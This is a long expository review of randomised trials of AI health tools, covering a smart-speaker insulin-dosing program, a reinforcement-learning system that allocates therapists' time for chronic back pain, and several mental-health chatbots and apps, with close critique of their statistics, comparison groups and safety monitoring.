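AI Consult's advice could help a patient only if a busy clinician read and acted on it. Two of the seven trials tested programs that skip this step. In one, a smart speaker told people with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. In the other, a program decided each week how much of a therapist's time a person with chronic back pain would get. The pain trial was seven times larger than the insulin trial, had a much stronger comparison group and passed the test its designers had set, but Yan counts it as a failure and the insulin trial as a success.

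### An insulin dose from a smart speaker

Many people with type 2 diabetes take a daily injection of basal insulin, a slow-acting form that works between meals and overnight. The right dose varies from person to person, so clinicians start with a low dose and raise it until blood sugar before breakfast reaches a target range. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) note in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* that clinicians typically make these changes at visits three to six months apart. At that pace, a person who needs eight increases will wait at least two years for the right dose.

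The team, at Stanford University, wrote software for an Amazon smart speaker that adjusts the dose at home. The patient's clinician first opens a web page and chooses a starting dose, a target range and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then checks in every day, which takes about two minutes:

1. The patient says "Alexa, check in with clinical trial."
2. The speaker asks about recent insulin use and fasting blood sugar, and the patient answers aloud.
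3. The software checks the answers against the clinician's rules. It changes the dose only if the patient has recorded enough readings and taken the insulin as instructed.
4. The speaker tells the patient which dose to take.
5. The answers appear on a web page, where the clinician can follow them and change the rules.

For example, a hypothetical set of rules might start at 10 units, set a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL, add two units when the last three readings average more than 130, and remove four units after any reading below 70. A patient on the starting dose with readings of 170, 165 and 160 would be told to take 12 units.

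The dosing rules came from the guidelines of two American endocrinology associations, and the same readings always led to the same dose. The AI was the voice interface, which turned speech into data. Nayak and colleagues say they did not design the system to let AI decide doses on its own, so a strict definition of AI would exclude this trial.

#### What the comparison group had

In the comparison group, clinicians adjusted insulin as they normally would, and a smart speaker reminded participants each day to fill in an online log of their blood sugar and insulin. Yan calls the AI tool a reminder system, but it was the comparison group that received reminders. Only the AI group could log by voice and get a new dose immediately. Over eight weeks, the AI group received an average of 7.3 automatic dose changes, while the comparison group had 1.6 changes. Both groups saw a diabetes clinician 1.3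 times per person.

The trial had five primary outcomes, shown in the first five rows below. The team called time to the optimal dose the key outcome, defined as the number of days until a patient's average blood sugar over three mornings reached the target.

| Outcome over eight weeks | Voice program (16 people) | Usual care and reminders (16 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to optimal dose | 15 days | more than 56 days | 0.006 |
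| Insulin adherence | 82.9% | 50.2% | 0.01 |
| Change in diabetes distress (0 to 20, higher is worse) | −1.9 | +1.7 | 0.03 |
| Change in score for attitudes to health technology | +0.3 | −1.1 | 0.06 |
| Change in score for attitudes to taking medicines | +0.8 | −0.1 | 0.46 |
| Reached target blood sugar (secondary) | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) | 0.005 |
| Change in fasting blood sugar (secondary) | −45.9 mg/dL | +23.0 mg/dL | 0.001 |

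The comparison group's median is "more than 56 days" because fewer than half of its members reached the target before the trial ended. Two of the five primary outcomes were not significant, but the result for the key outcome would remain significant after correcting for five outcomes.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Nayak and colleagues randomised 39 people and analysed 32, leaving out seven who never completed enrolment. They call this an intention-to-treat analysis, although it excludes people who had already been randomised. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) raise some concern about these exclusions in their review of randomised trials, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*.

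In a trial this small, seven people could change whether the result is statistically significant. Suppose four of them were in the AI group and three in the comparison group. If none of the seven had reached the target, the result would be 13 of 20 against 4 of 19, which is still significant. If only the three in the comparison group had reached it, the result would be 13 of 20 against 7 of 19, which is not. The second case is extreme, and the true result is probably closer to the first.

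The logs are a bigger problem. The researchers calculated adherence from what participants recorded, so a person in the comparison group who injected insulin every day but filled in the log half the time would score 50%. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell skipped insulin from skipped log entries. The comparison group's scores averaged 50%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 43 points, close to the maximum of about 50 that would occur if everyone scored either 0 or 100. The group therefore probably included some people who logged nearly everything and others who logged almost nothing. People in the AI group had to report their readings to get their next dose, and they did so on 50 of the 56 days.

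Missing entries also affect the key outcome, because a patient can't be shown to have reached the target without three recorded mornings. The researchers filled gaps from medical records, but patients had so few visits that the records are unlikely to show the exact day they reached it.

The blood sugar readings are better evidence that the program worked. Fourteen of the 16 people in the comparison group recorded enough of them, and their blood sugar went up while the AI group's went down. Missing entries alone would not easily produce that pattern, and the far larger number of dose changes is a plausible explanation for it. Still, it is odd that blood sugar rose in people whose clinicians were supposed to be starting or adjusting their insulin, and Nayak and colleagues concede that this may have exaggerated the benefit. The trial's small size also makes exaggeration likely. The team planned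 for 32 people, which gave the trial a good chance of detecting only a very large effect (84% reaching the target against 40%), so a modest benefit could reach significance only if chance inflated it. The confidence interval for the difference in the share reaching the target runs from 21 to 91 points in the program's favour.

Nobody was masked, so people who received the plain speaker knew it and may have been disappointed, which could explain part of the difference in distress. The trial was also too short to use HbA1c, the standard blood test for diabetes, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. It is unknown whether people would still talk to the speaker every day after a year, and Nayak and colleagues cite studies in which use of digital health devices declined over time.

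The trial provides little evidence about rare harms. The AI group had 11 episodes of mildly low blood sugar, and the comparison group recorded 10 but may have had more. Neither group had a severe episode, but zero cases in 16 people is compatible with an eight-week risk of up to about one in five.

The trial cannot show that the voice interface itself helped because, as Nayak and colleagues acknowledge, it did not compare the interface with a phone app or printed chart that used the same rules. Either might have worked just as well, since earlier studies had found that patients can safely adjust their own insulin.

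### A program that allocates therapists' time

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for chronic pain teaches people to pace their activity, relax and question thoughts that make pain harder to live with. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) recommends ten weekly sessions, but therapists are scarce. In the trial protocol, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) cite a survey in which half of VA facilities offered no psychological service for pain. They also argue that some patients improve after one or two sessions while others need many more, and that neither clinicians nor patients may be able to tell in advance how many a patient will need.

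The trial enrolled 278 VA patients with chronic back pain in Michigan and Connecticut. Their average age was 64, and 89% were men. Everyone followed the same ten-week course, which included a handbook, eight pain-coping skills, a pedometer and a walking goal set 10% above the previous week's average.

The comparison group was offered a 45-minute phone call with a therapist every week. According to Psychiatric News' *Artificial Intelligence May Help More Patients Access Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2022), the therapist reviewed the patient's step counts, practised skills, taught a new one and worked through any obstacles to the week's goals. These calls are close to the full recommended treatment and much harder to match than the occasional clinic visits in the insulin trial.

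Patients in the AI group answered a short automated phone call each day about their steps, sleep, mood, pain and practice. Each week the program used the answers to choose between a 45-minute call with the therapist, a 15-minute call with the therapist, and a recorded message in which the therapist commented on the patient's reports.

#### How the program chose

The program used reinforcement learning, a kind of AI that tries different actions, receives a score for each result and shifts toward the actions that score well. The protocol specified step counts as the score. In the trial, the score also included how much pain interfered with the patient's life, according to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022).

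The protocol names the algorithm as LinUCB. In its standard form, LinUCB describes a patient's current situation as a list of numbers, x, and calculates a value for each type of contact, a:

value(a) = θₐ · x + α √(x · Aₐ⁻¹x)

Here θₐ · x is the predicted score. It is a weighted sum of the patient's numbers, with weights θₐ estimated from earlier weeks in which patients had contact a. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. Aₐ summarises the situations in which the program has already tried contact a, so the bonus is large when it has seldom tried that contact with similar patients. The constant α sets how much the bonus counts. The program chooses the contact with the highest value, as in this invented week:

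| Contact | Predicted score | Bonus for uncertainty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45-minute call | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 15-minute call | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Recorded message | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

The program picks the 15-minute call even though it predicts a slightly better result from the long one. If the patient does well, the program predicts a higher score for short calls with similar patients. The bonus for short calls shrinks whatever the result, because the program has more data on them. Without a bonus, the program might keep choosing long calls and never learn that short ones work as well.

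Piette and colleagues also limited what the program could do. Every patient was to start with a full-length session. An expert panel could add rules, such as giving two long sessions to a patient whose activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row. When patients didn't report, the program was to make cautious choices, at the extreme a long session every week. In the trial, it had the data it needed for 94% of its decisions.

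The program kept learning during the trial, and the team assigned 1.4 patients to it for every one in the comparison group to give it more data. It therefore had less data to draw on for the first patients than for the last. As with AI Consult's first study, the result is an average across versions of software that changed during the trial.

#### Why "not significantly different" was a success

The primary outcome was the score on the Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire, a list of 24 statements about how back pain limits daily life. Each statement that applies adds a point, so higher scores are worse. The registry record copied in trials.co's *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* gives the hypothesis that outcomes would be "no worse (and possibly better)" with the program, and that it would use less of therapists' time. Testing whether outcomes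 are no worse requires a non-inferiority trial, and the team set the margin at two points, the smallest difference that patients would be likely to notice.

According to the 2022 article's abstract, reproduced by Neuroscience News, disability at three months, the main time point, was 0.72 points lower in the AI group than in the comparison group (confidence interval 2.06 points lower to 0.62 points higher). Even at the unfavourable end of that interval, the program was only 0.62 points worse than the therapists, well within the two-point margin. It would also have passed with a one-point margin, whereas the Swedish mammography trial would have failed if its own margin had been slightly stricter.

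The p-value below 0.001 in the abstract is for the test against the margin, and means that a result this good would be very unlikely if the program were really two points worse. The ordinary test for any difference between the groups gives a p-value of about 0.29 from the same figures. Yan's count is based on significant differences, so it misses this trial's success.

The result also depended on the trial's size. With 30 patients and the same 0.72-point difference, the confidence interval would have extended to roughly 3.4 points worse, and the program would have failed.

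Finding that the program is no worse than therapy matters only if the therapy works, and the trial had no untreated group to test that. Piette and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found moderate to large effects of CBT on pain. A more recent trial, described in ConsultantLive's *Remote CBT for Chronic Pain Shows Modest but Lasting Benefits*, found only a modest advantage over usual care, though it lasted a year. If telephone therapy lowers disability by just one point, a program with no benefit could still fall within the two-point margin. The upper limit of 0.62 is more reassuring than the margin because it is below one point.

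The comparison group was also easier to match because only 57% of its patients completed all ten weeks, against 82% in the AI group. The trial compares the program with therapy as veterans actually used it, which is probably what a health system wants to know, but a full course of therapy might have done better. The two completion rates also aren't fully comparable, because listening to a recorded message is easier than keeping a 45-minute appointment.

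#### Was the program better, and how much time did it save?

After six months, 37% of the AI group had improved by at least 30% on the disability questionnaire, compared with 19% of the comparison group (p = 0.01). The average difference was 1.24 points in favour of the AI group, with a confidence interval from 2.48 points better to no difference. That is smaller than the two points the team considered meaningful. The groups did not differ significantly on the secondary outcomes, such as average pain intensity. Patients rated their own disability and knew which treatment they had received. The trial provides good evidence that the program is no worse than a therapist, but only weak evidence that it is better.

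According to the abstract, the program used less than half the therapist time of standard therapy, while Healio and Psychiatric News quote 30% from the article. A full course of ten 45-minute calls takes 450 minutes, so 30% is 135 minutes, or one long call and six short ones. The 30% seems to compare the program with a full course, although many comparison patients skipped calls. If they had attended seven calls on average, therapists would have spent 315 minutes on each of them, and 135 minutes is 43% of that, which could explain the two figures. The 30% is also calculated from the mix of session types, so it may leave out the time therapists spent reading reports and recording messages. Even so, the saving is large. Before the trial, the team had predicted from simulations that the program would use 44% of the therapist time.

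The algorithm's contribution is less certain. Perhaps most patients don't need ten long calls, and a fixed schedule of one long call and some short ones might have worked as well. The daily automated calls, which the comparison group did not get, may also have helped by keeping patients focused on their goals. A third group with the same daily calls and a fixed schedule would have tested both explanations.

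According to Syfrah, the team posted its results in the registry on 2 September 2021, eleven months before the article appeared. The record lists back pain as the condition and has "Artificial Intelligence" only in its title and descriptions, which fits the earlier guess that Yan's search of the condition box also covers titles.

### Other trials of AI and insulin

Rodrigues and colleagues searched three databases up to July 2026 and found seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin management. They excluded programs that follow fixed rules, unless another part of the system uses AI. The voice assistant qualified because of its conversational interface.

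| System | People randomised | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEPPER, a mealtime dose calculator that adapts to the user | 50 | Ordinary calculator | 62.5% of time in target range against 58.4% (p = 0.27) |
| ABC4D, another adaptive calculator | 37 | Ordinary calculator | Time in range up 0.1 points against 1.9 (p = 0.53) |
| Pump control that uses a smartwatch to detect exercise | 25 | Similar system in which the user confirms exercise | 1.3% of time with low blood sugar against 2.5% (p = 0.46) |
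| Voice assistant (Nayak and colleagues) | 39 | Usual care and reminders | 15 days to optimal dose against more than 56 (p = 0.006) |
| Neural-network pump controller | 15 | The controller it imitates | 86.1% of time in range against 87.3% |
| AIDANET, a fully automatic pump system | 6 | Participants' own pump systems | Average blood sugar 161 mg/dL against 168, not tested for significance |
| iNCDSS, dose advice for hospital doctors | 149 | Senior diabetes specialists | 76.4% of time in range against 73.6%; non-inferior |

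The seven trials randomised 321 people, nearly half of them in the hospital trial. Only the voice assistant clearly outperformed its comparison group on a primary outcome. That group relied on occasional clinic visits, while the other systems were compared with a working device or with specialists, which left less room for improvement.

Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that systems that adjust insulin automatically or guide frequent dose changes do better than those that offer advice for the patient to accept or reject. The trials in the table give little support for this. The fully automatic system looked better than usual care in a pilot with six people, while the neural-network controller only matched the program it copies. The smartwatch system missed its primary outcome. Most of the support comes from the voice assistant, whose advantage could equally be due to its comparison group.

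#### ABC4D and the doses people turned down

ABC4D helps people with type 1 diabetes work out the insulin dose for each meal. An ordinary calculator applies a fixed formula, whereas ABC4D uses case-based reasoning. It stores past meals with their circumstances and results, finds the one most similar to the meal the user is about to eat, and corrects the dose if blood sugar went too high or too low after that earlier meal.

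In the British crossover trial, participants used each calculator for 12 weeks, in random order, with a six-week break in between. The primary outcome was the change in the share of time between 7 am and 10 pm that blood sugar stayed within the target range. The median change was 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and 1.9 with the ordinary calculator (p = 0.53). The analysis included 33 of the 37 people randomised, so the trial could have missed a small benefit from ABC4D, but the observed difference favoured the ordinary calculator.

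Participants accepted 78.7% of the doses ABC4D recommended, compared with 93.5% from the ordinary calculator (p = 0.009). They also reduced ABC4D's doses by more than the calculator's. Rodrigues and colleagues think this lack of trust may have limited the benefit. But the typical participant had lived with diabetes for 15 years, and may have been right to reject a dose that looked too high. The acceptance rate can't show which explanation is correct. For AI Consult, an expert panel judged whether the advice was sound and the refusals justified, and a similar review of ABC4D's doses would help to answer this question.

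In the other trials, the benefit of accepting the advice also depended on how good the advice was. Participants accepted 87% of PEPPER's doses, but PEPPER did not significantly improve blood sugar either, although its trial ended early because the maker discontinued a device. In the hospital trial, doctors followed 98.9% of the program's advice, and the results were about as good as specialists achieve on their own, which was the trial's aim.

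### No second trial of either system

Neither the voice assistant nor the pain program appears to have had a second randomised trial. For the voice assistant, Rodrigues and colleagues list only the 2023 trial, though they considered only articles in English. The pain trial's registry record, last updated in July 2023, lists no repeat trial among its related publications.

Piette's team has also applied the same learning method to opioid-related risk. *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, 2023) describes PowerED, a program for people who had misused opioid painkillers and visited an emergency department because of pain. Each week for 12 weeks, it chose between a short automated call, a longer automated call and 20 minutes with a counsellor. When it predicted the same benefit from a counsellor and an automated call, it chose the automated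 call. The share of counsellor sessions fell from 33.5% in the first five weeks of the study to 16.4% after week 125, and patients' self-reported risk scores improved as the program gained experience.

This shows that the program learned to use less of the counsellors' time, but not that its choices caused the improvement. The analysis covers only the 228 patients who got PowerED, not the comparison group. Patients who joined late may have differed from those who joined early, especially because the pandemic forced the team to recruit some by telephone instead of in the emergency department. If the comparison group's risk scores improved just as much over the same months, the program's learning would not explain the improvement.

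## Trials of chatbots, voice coaches and app recommendations for depression and anxiety

The pain program still gave most patients some time with a therapist, but the other three of the seven trials tested software that people with low mood or anxiety use largely on their own. The three products were a chatbot, a voice coach and a set of small apps with a recommendation feature. Yan counts only the chatbot trial as a success.

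All three trials relied on questionnaires that participants filled in themselves. The PHQ-9 measures how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, with a total of 0 to 21. On both, a score of 5 to 9 means mild symptoms and 10 to 14 means moderate symptoms. Participants knew whether they had the software, which could have biased their answers.

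### A scripted chatbot for people with arthritis or diabetes

Wysa is a phone app with a chatbot that takes users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and similar treatments. Its AI interprets what people type, but its replies come from content that psychologists helped to design. If a user types "I slept badly because my knees hurt", a scripted chatbot sorts the message into a category it covers, such as poor sleep, and returns the reply or exercise written for that category. At other points the user can only choose from a few set answers.

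In *Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot for People With Chronic Diseases*, MacNeill, Doucet and Luke (2024) randomised 79 Canadians aged 19 to 65 with arthritis or diabetes and asked half of them to use the chatbot Wysa at least twice a week for four weeks. Participants didn't need to be depressed to join, and their average PHQ-9 depression score at the start was 8.2, which is mild. The trial excluded anyone in treatment with a mental health professional, whereas people in a later trial of Wysa were waiting for therapy from Britain's National Health Service.

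The comparison group received only the questionnaires. The investigator did not tell these participants that the study involved an app, so they had no reason to feel they had missed out.

| Average score | Start | Week 2 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9), Wysa | 8.65 | 7.18 | 5.26 | −3.39 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), no intervention | 7.82 | 7.41 | 7.56 | −0.26 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7), Wysa | 7.44 | 5.85 | 4.74 | −2.70 |
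| Anxiety (GAD-7), no intervention | 6.09 | 6.32 | 6.56 | +0.47 |
| Stress (0 to 40), Wysa | 19.00 | 18.56 | 17.06 | −1.94 |
| Stress (0 to 40), no intervention | 17.53 | 17.47 | 17.35 | −0.18 |

Changes in depression and anxiety differed significantly between the two groups (p < 0.001 for each), but changes in stress did not (p = 0.16). MacNeill and colleagues don't single out any of the three outcomes as primary. The depression and anxiety results would remain significant after correction for testing three outcomes, so Yan's classification is fair.

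The article gives no confidence intervals for these differences. Its test statistics imply that depression scores fell by 3.1 points more with Wysa, with an interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.7, and the figures for anxiety are almost the same. Some of this is probably because the Wysa group began 0.8 points worse on depression and 1.4 points worse on anxiety, and groups with higher scores tend to drift back towards the average. At week 4, the Wysa group's depression score was 2.3 points better, with an interval from 4.9 points better to 0.3 points worse. Adjusting for starting scores would probably put the benefit for depression between 2.3 and 3.1 points.

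Eleven of the 79 participants are missing from the analysis. Two left in the first week, one because the app would not install and one because she disliked talking to the chatbot. Another turned out to be ineligible. The team excluded the other eight for missing data, for failing checks that they were reading the questions, or for outlying scores. Excluding outliers is risky because it can remove people whose mood collapsed during the study.

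With a comparison group that gets nothing, researchers cannot tell whether the chatbot's content helped or whether any friendly daily app would have done the same. MacNeill and colleagues recommend adding a placebo or an active treatment in future. Users liked Wysa's convenience and felt it did not judge them. Most of their complaints were that the conversation was unnatural, repetitive or generic at times. A few wanted the app to recognise that a bad day might be due to physical symptoms.

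### A voice coach and its brain scans

Lumen is a voice coach that runs on Amazon's Alexa. It delivers problem-solving treatment, in which a person names a problem, sets a goal, lists possible solutions, chooses one, makes a plan and later reviews how it went. These steps are the same for every problem, so they suit a scripted program. Lumen links short exchanges built around questions such as "what is your goal?" and uses AI mainly to recognise speech. In an earlier usability study, *Design and Formative Evaluation of a Virtual Voice-Based Coach for Problem-solving Treatment*, users found the conversations impersonal and not very emotionally engaging.

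*Effects of a virtual voice-based coach delivering problem-solving treatment on emotional distress* (Kannampallil, Ajilore and colleagues, 2023) is the main report of the trial. The researchers screened 1,049 people in Chicago and randomised 63 with mild to moderate depression or anxiety, 42 to Lumen, the voice coach, and 21 to a waiting list. The Lumen group had eight sessions of about 12 minutes over 12 weeks. People on the waiting list answered surveys and could use Lumen after the trial ended at 16 weeks.

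The trial had two primary aims. The first was to measure the effect on activity in the amygdala, which responds to threat, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold back impulses. In-person problem-solving treatment seems to influence both regions. The second aim was to measure the effect on symptoms, using the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale.

| Change over 16 weeks, Lumen compared with waiting list | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
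|---|---|---|
| Depression score (0 to 21) | −1.33 | −3.26 to 0.60 |
| Anxiety score (0 to 21) | −1.58 | −3.82 to 0.66 |
| Both scores added (0 to 42) | −2.89 | −6.76 to 0.99 |
| Right prefrontal activity | −0.20 | −0.61 to 0.22 |
| Left prefrontal activity | −0.11 | −0.39 to 0.17 |
| Right amygdala activity | −0.07 | −0.33 to 0.19 |
| Left amygdala activity | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.27 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these differences is statistically significant. But this was a pilot trial to show whether a larger one would be worthwhile, and the team had decided in advance to count a difference as meaningful if it was at least 0.3 standard deviations in Lumen's favour. All three symptom scores and one of the four brain measures met this threshold. The threshold is low enough that, in a trial of this size, a program with no effect would meet it on any one outcome about 13% of the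 time.

Kannampallil and colleagues report effects of 0.49 to 0.55 standard deviations on symptoms, which they call medium. These figures match the raw changes in each group, which are not adjusted for the Lumen group's worse starting scores. The adjusted differences in the table are 0.33 to 0.37 standard deviations. They also state that the benefits exceeded the smallest difference that matters to patients, which earlier research put at 1.5 to 1.7 points. The raw differences of 1.95 and 2.39 points exceed this range, but the adjusted difference for depression falls below it and the one for anxiety is only just within it.

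Activity in the right prefrontal region fell in the Lumen group, which the team regards as an improvement because overactivity there is linked to depression. But the Lumen users who reported better problem-solving and less avoidance were those whose activity rose, so it is difficult to treat both findings as signs that the coach works.

Retention was high, with 61 of the 63 participants assessed at 16 weeks and 34 of the 42 Lumen users completing all eight sessions. Support from staff contributed a good deal to this. A health coach ran an orientation session, phoned participants around the time of their first session to solve technical problems, and called those who fell behind. Participants also received up to $150, or $50 and an iPad to keep. A member of the public who downloaded a voice coach would not get this support or payment.

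#### The analysis that Yan cites

The secondary analysis that Yan cites is by Lv, Kannampallil and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between User Interaction and Treatment Response of a Voice-Based Coach*, and covers only the 42 people who had Lumen. Their average PHQ-9 score fell from 10.3 just before the first session to 6.9 just before the eighth. But at enrolment it had been 12.7, so about 2.4 points of improvement came before the coaching started. (Four of the 42 gave no score at the first session, which could account for a little of this.)

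A fall like this is expected. People tend to join a depression trial when they feel especially bad, and this one admitted only those who scored above a threshold. Many would score lower a few weeks later whatever happened. This effect, called regression to the mean, may also explain some of the later improvement.

Lv and colleagues mainly studied how people got on with the coach. Alexa failed to interpret a user's words an average of 4.7 times in the first session, 6.5 times in the second and 2.9 times in the last. These failures had no clear relationship with improvement. Users who felt a stronger alliance with the coach, meaning shared goals and a bond, improved more. Each extra point of average alliance on a seven-point scale went with 1.13 points more improvement on the PHQ-9 (interval 0.10 to 2.16). A good bond may help people recover, or people who are recovering may think better of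 their coach. Only 22 to 33 users rated the alliance after any given session, and those who disliked Lumen may have been less likely to respond.

### Recommending the next app

IntelliCare consists of 12 small apps, each for one skill, such as setting goals, relaxing or sleeping better. Most take less than 30 seconds to use. Another app, called Hub, links them and can recommend a new one each week. The recommendations come from an AI engine trained on the records of about 100,000 people who had downloaded the apps. It suggests apps that someone with a similar pattern of use is likely to keep using.

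Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the Effects of Coaching and Receipt of App Recommendations*, randomised 301 American adults with depression or anxiety. All of them got the apps for eight weeks. The trial had a factorial design, meaning that each participant was randomised on both coaching and app recommendations so that the two could be tested at once.

| Participants | Weekly recommendations | No recommendations |
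|---|---|---|
| Human coach | 74 | 76 |
| No coach | 75 | 76 |

The researchers measure the effect of the recommendations by comparing the 149 people in the first column with the 152 in the second. Half of each column had a coach, so coaching cannot explain a difference between them. Comparing the rows gives the effect of coaching, so one trial of 301 people tests both interventions. The results are easiest to interpret when neither intervention changes the effect of the other, and the team found no sign that either did. The coaches held one long phone call with each person and then sent two or three text messages a week. People without a coach had only a short call at the start.

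Mohr and colleagues based the trial's sample size on how long people kept using the apps, which makes this the primary outcome in practice. They expected about half to have stopped by week 7, but the typical participant used an app on the last day of the eight weeks, which left the recommendations little room to prolong use.

| Outcome | With recommendations | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
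| Time until last use (share still active at week 7, with interval) | 88.6% (83.6 to 93.8) | 85.5% (80.1 to 91.3) | 0.06 |
| Median number of times people used an app | 232 | 202 | 0.04 |
| PHQ-9 at start, week 8 and six months after treatment | 13.0, 7.5, 7.7 | 13.4, 8.1, 7.6 | 0.04 |
| GAD-7 at the same points | 11.9, 7.1, 6.7 | 12.1, 7.2, 6.6 | 0.82 |

The recommendations therefore narrowly missed the primary outcome, though they increased use of the apps. Average depression scores improved by similar amounts in both groups, falling by 5.5 points with recommendations and 5.3 without by week 8. Six months after treatment the falls were 5.3 and 5.8, so the group without recommendations had improved slightly more. Calculated from the unadjusted scores, the gap at week 8 is 0.6 points in favour of recommendations, with a confidence interval from about 1.8 points better to 0.6 points worse.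 Mohr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the recommendations improved depression, and call the difference large. Their p-value of 0.04 comes from a test of whether the two groups followed different paths over the whole follow-up, and a significant result there doesn't mean either group ended up better.

The human coaches made more difference. At week 8, people with a coach scored 1.3 points lower on the PHQ-9 than people without one (p = 0.06 for coaching over the whole follow-up) and 0.7 points lower on the GAD-7 (p = 0.03). People with a coach also tried a median of 11 apps, compared with 7 for those without.

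Even the extra app use may have had nothing to do with the learned matching. *Exploring the Use of Multiple Mental Health Apps Within a Platform* describes an earlier field trial in which the Hub recommended apps at random because the team did not yet have data to guide its choices. The 2019 trial compared matched recommendations with none, so it could not show whether a weekly notification about a randomly chosen app would have worked as well. A group that received one would have isolated the AI's contribution.

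All four groups improved by more than five points on the PHQ-9, but the trial had no group without the apps. Mohr and colleagues decided against one because anyone could download the apps free from Google's app store. They accept that the improvement could be due to the natural course of symptoms, people's expectations or repeated questioning. Slightly more people dropped out of the coached groups, mostly before starting, and overall losses were about 3%. Filling in the missing scores statistically did not change the conclusions.

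### Therabot, which writes its own replies

A Dartmouth College team that included a psychiatrist and a psychologist wrote model conversations between therapists and patients and trained Therabot on them. Therabot is a generative chatbot, so it could respond to different complaints, such as sore knees and lost sleep, in the same sentence.

The worst a scripted chatbot can do is give a reply that does not fit, and a clinician can read every possible reply before any patient uses it. Therabot generates its replies, so nobody can check them all in advance. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that more than 90% of replies matched good practice in evaluations of earlier versions. It quotes Michael Heinz, who led the trial, as saying that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back."

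The trial randomised 210 adults with symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder, 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Dartmouth says the participants had been diagnosed, but Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) notes that they reported the symptoms themselves. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could then use it as they liked for another four. The primary outcomes were changes in symptoms.

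After four weeks, the PHQ-9 depression score had dropped by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list, a difference of 3.5 points. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved significantly more with Therabot. The difference in depression scores was similar to Wysa's 3.1 points over its comparison group, although Wysa's users had milder symptoms and so less room to improve.

Dartmouth's announcement gives larger figures, with average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in symptoms of anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages cover only the Therabot group, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. In the first four weeks, people on the waiting list improved 43% as much on the PHQ-9 as Therabot's users did. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list also tends to overstate its effect. Nicholas Jacobson, the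 senior researcher, compares the results with those of the best outpatient therapy, but no group in the trial saw a therapist, so this comparison depends on studies of other patients.

### What went wrong, and who was watching

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, tested a chatbot called Therabot. According to the Dartmouth centre's summary of the trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times after inappropriate replies such as medical advice. Users sent about 260 messages each, or some 26,000 in total, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages.

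That is a low rate per conversation, but if 100,000 similar people used the program, staff would have to intervene about 14,000 times over the same period. Most of these cases would presumably reflect how ill the users were, not a fault in the software. People on the waiting list had no conversations to monitor, so the trial can't show whether Therabot made such crises more or less common. When the program detects a risk, it also offers a button that calls the emergency services or a crisis line. The trial tested the chatbot only under staff supervision, and Heinz says that no generative program is ready to work on its own in mental health.

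The articles on Wysa, Lumen and IntelliCare give no counts of adverse events. Their safeguards differed a good deal:

- MacNeill and colleagues kept their surveys anonymous and printed a referral to a doctor or crisis service on them, so they could not readily have traced an alarming answer to a person.
- In the IntelliCare trial, a text message that suggested self-harm set off an automatic safety reply and an alert to the coach. The team excluded anyone with a suicide plan and the intention to act on it.
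- The Lumen team had a safety monitor, and acknowledges that 63 people are too few to reveal uncommon harms.

### Larger and later trials of generative chatbots

A generative chatbot for maternal health had no effect on mood in a trial almost twice the size of Therabot's. Researchers randomised 400 Americans from ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a young baby, giving half the chatbot and half a children's book every month (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). After a year, the difference between the groups was 0.10 points on the GAD-7 (interval −0.77 to 0.96) and −0.23 on the PHQ-9 (−1.05 to 0.59).

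These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a benefit of much more than one point, far below Therabot's 3.5. The two trials don't contradict each other, because they differed in participants, timing and purpose. The maternal trial enrolled people by pregnancy and ethnicity, not symptoms, so many probably had little depression to relieve, and it measured them after 12 months instead of four weeks. Its chatbot was also for maternal health, not therapy. People who used it more reported longer sleep but also more anxiety, possibly because anxious people had more questions.

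Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomised 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depression scores compared with questionnaires alone, but neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. The therapy chatbot's advantage over ChatGPT on the PHQ-9 depression scale was only 0.19 points (p = 0.87). With about 60 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit in trials with an untreated comparison group may come from having something responsive to write to rather than from the therapeutic method.

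ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform for 12 weeks had lower anxiety scores than students in face-to-face group therapy.

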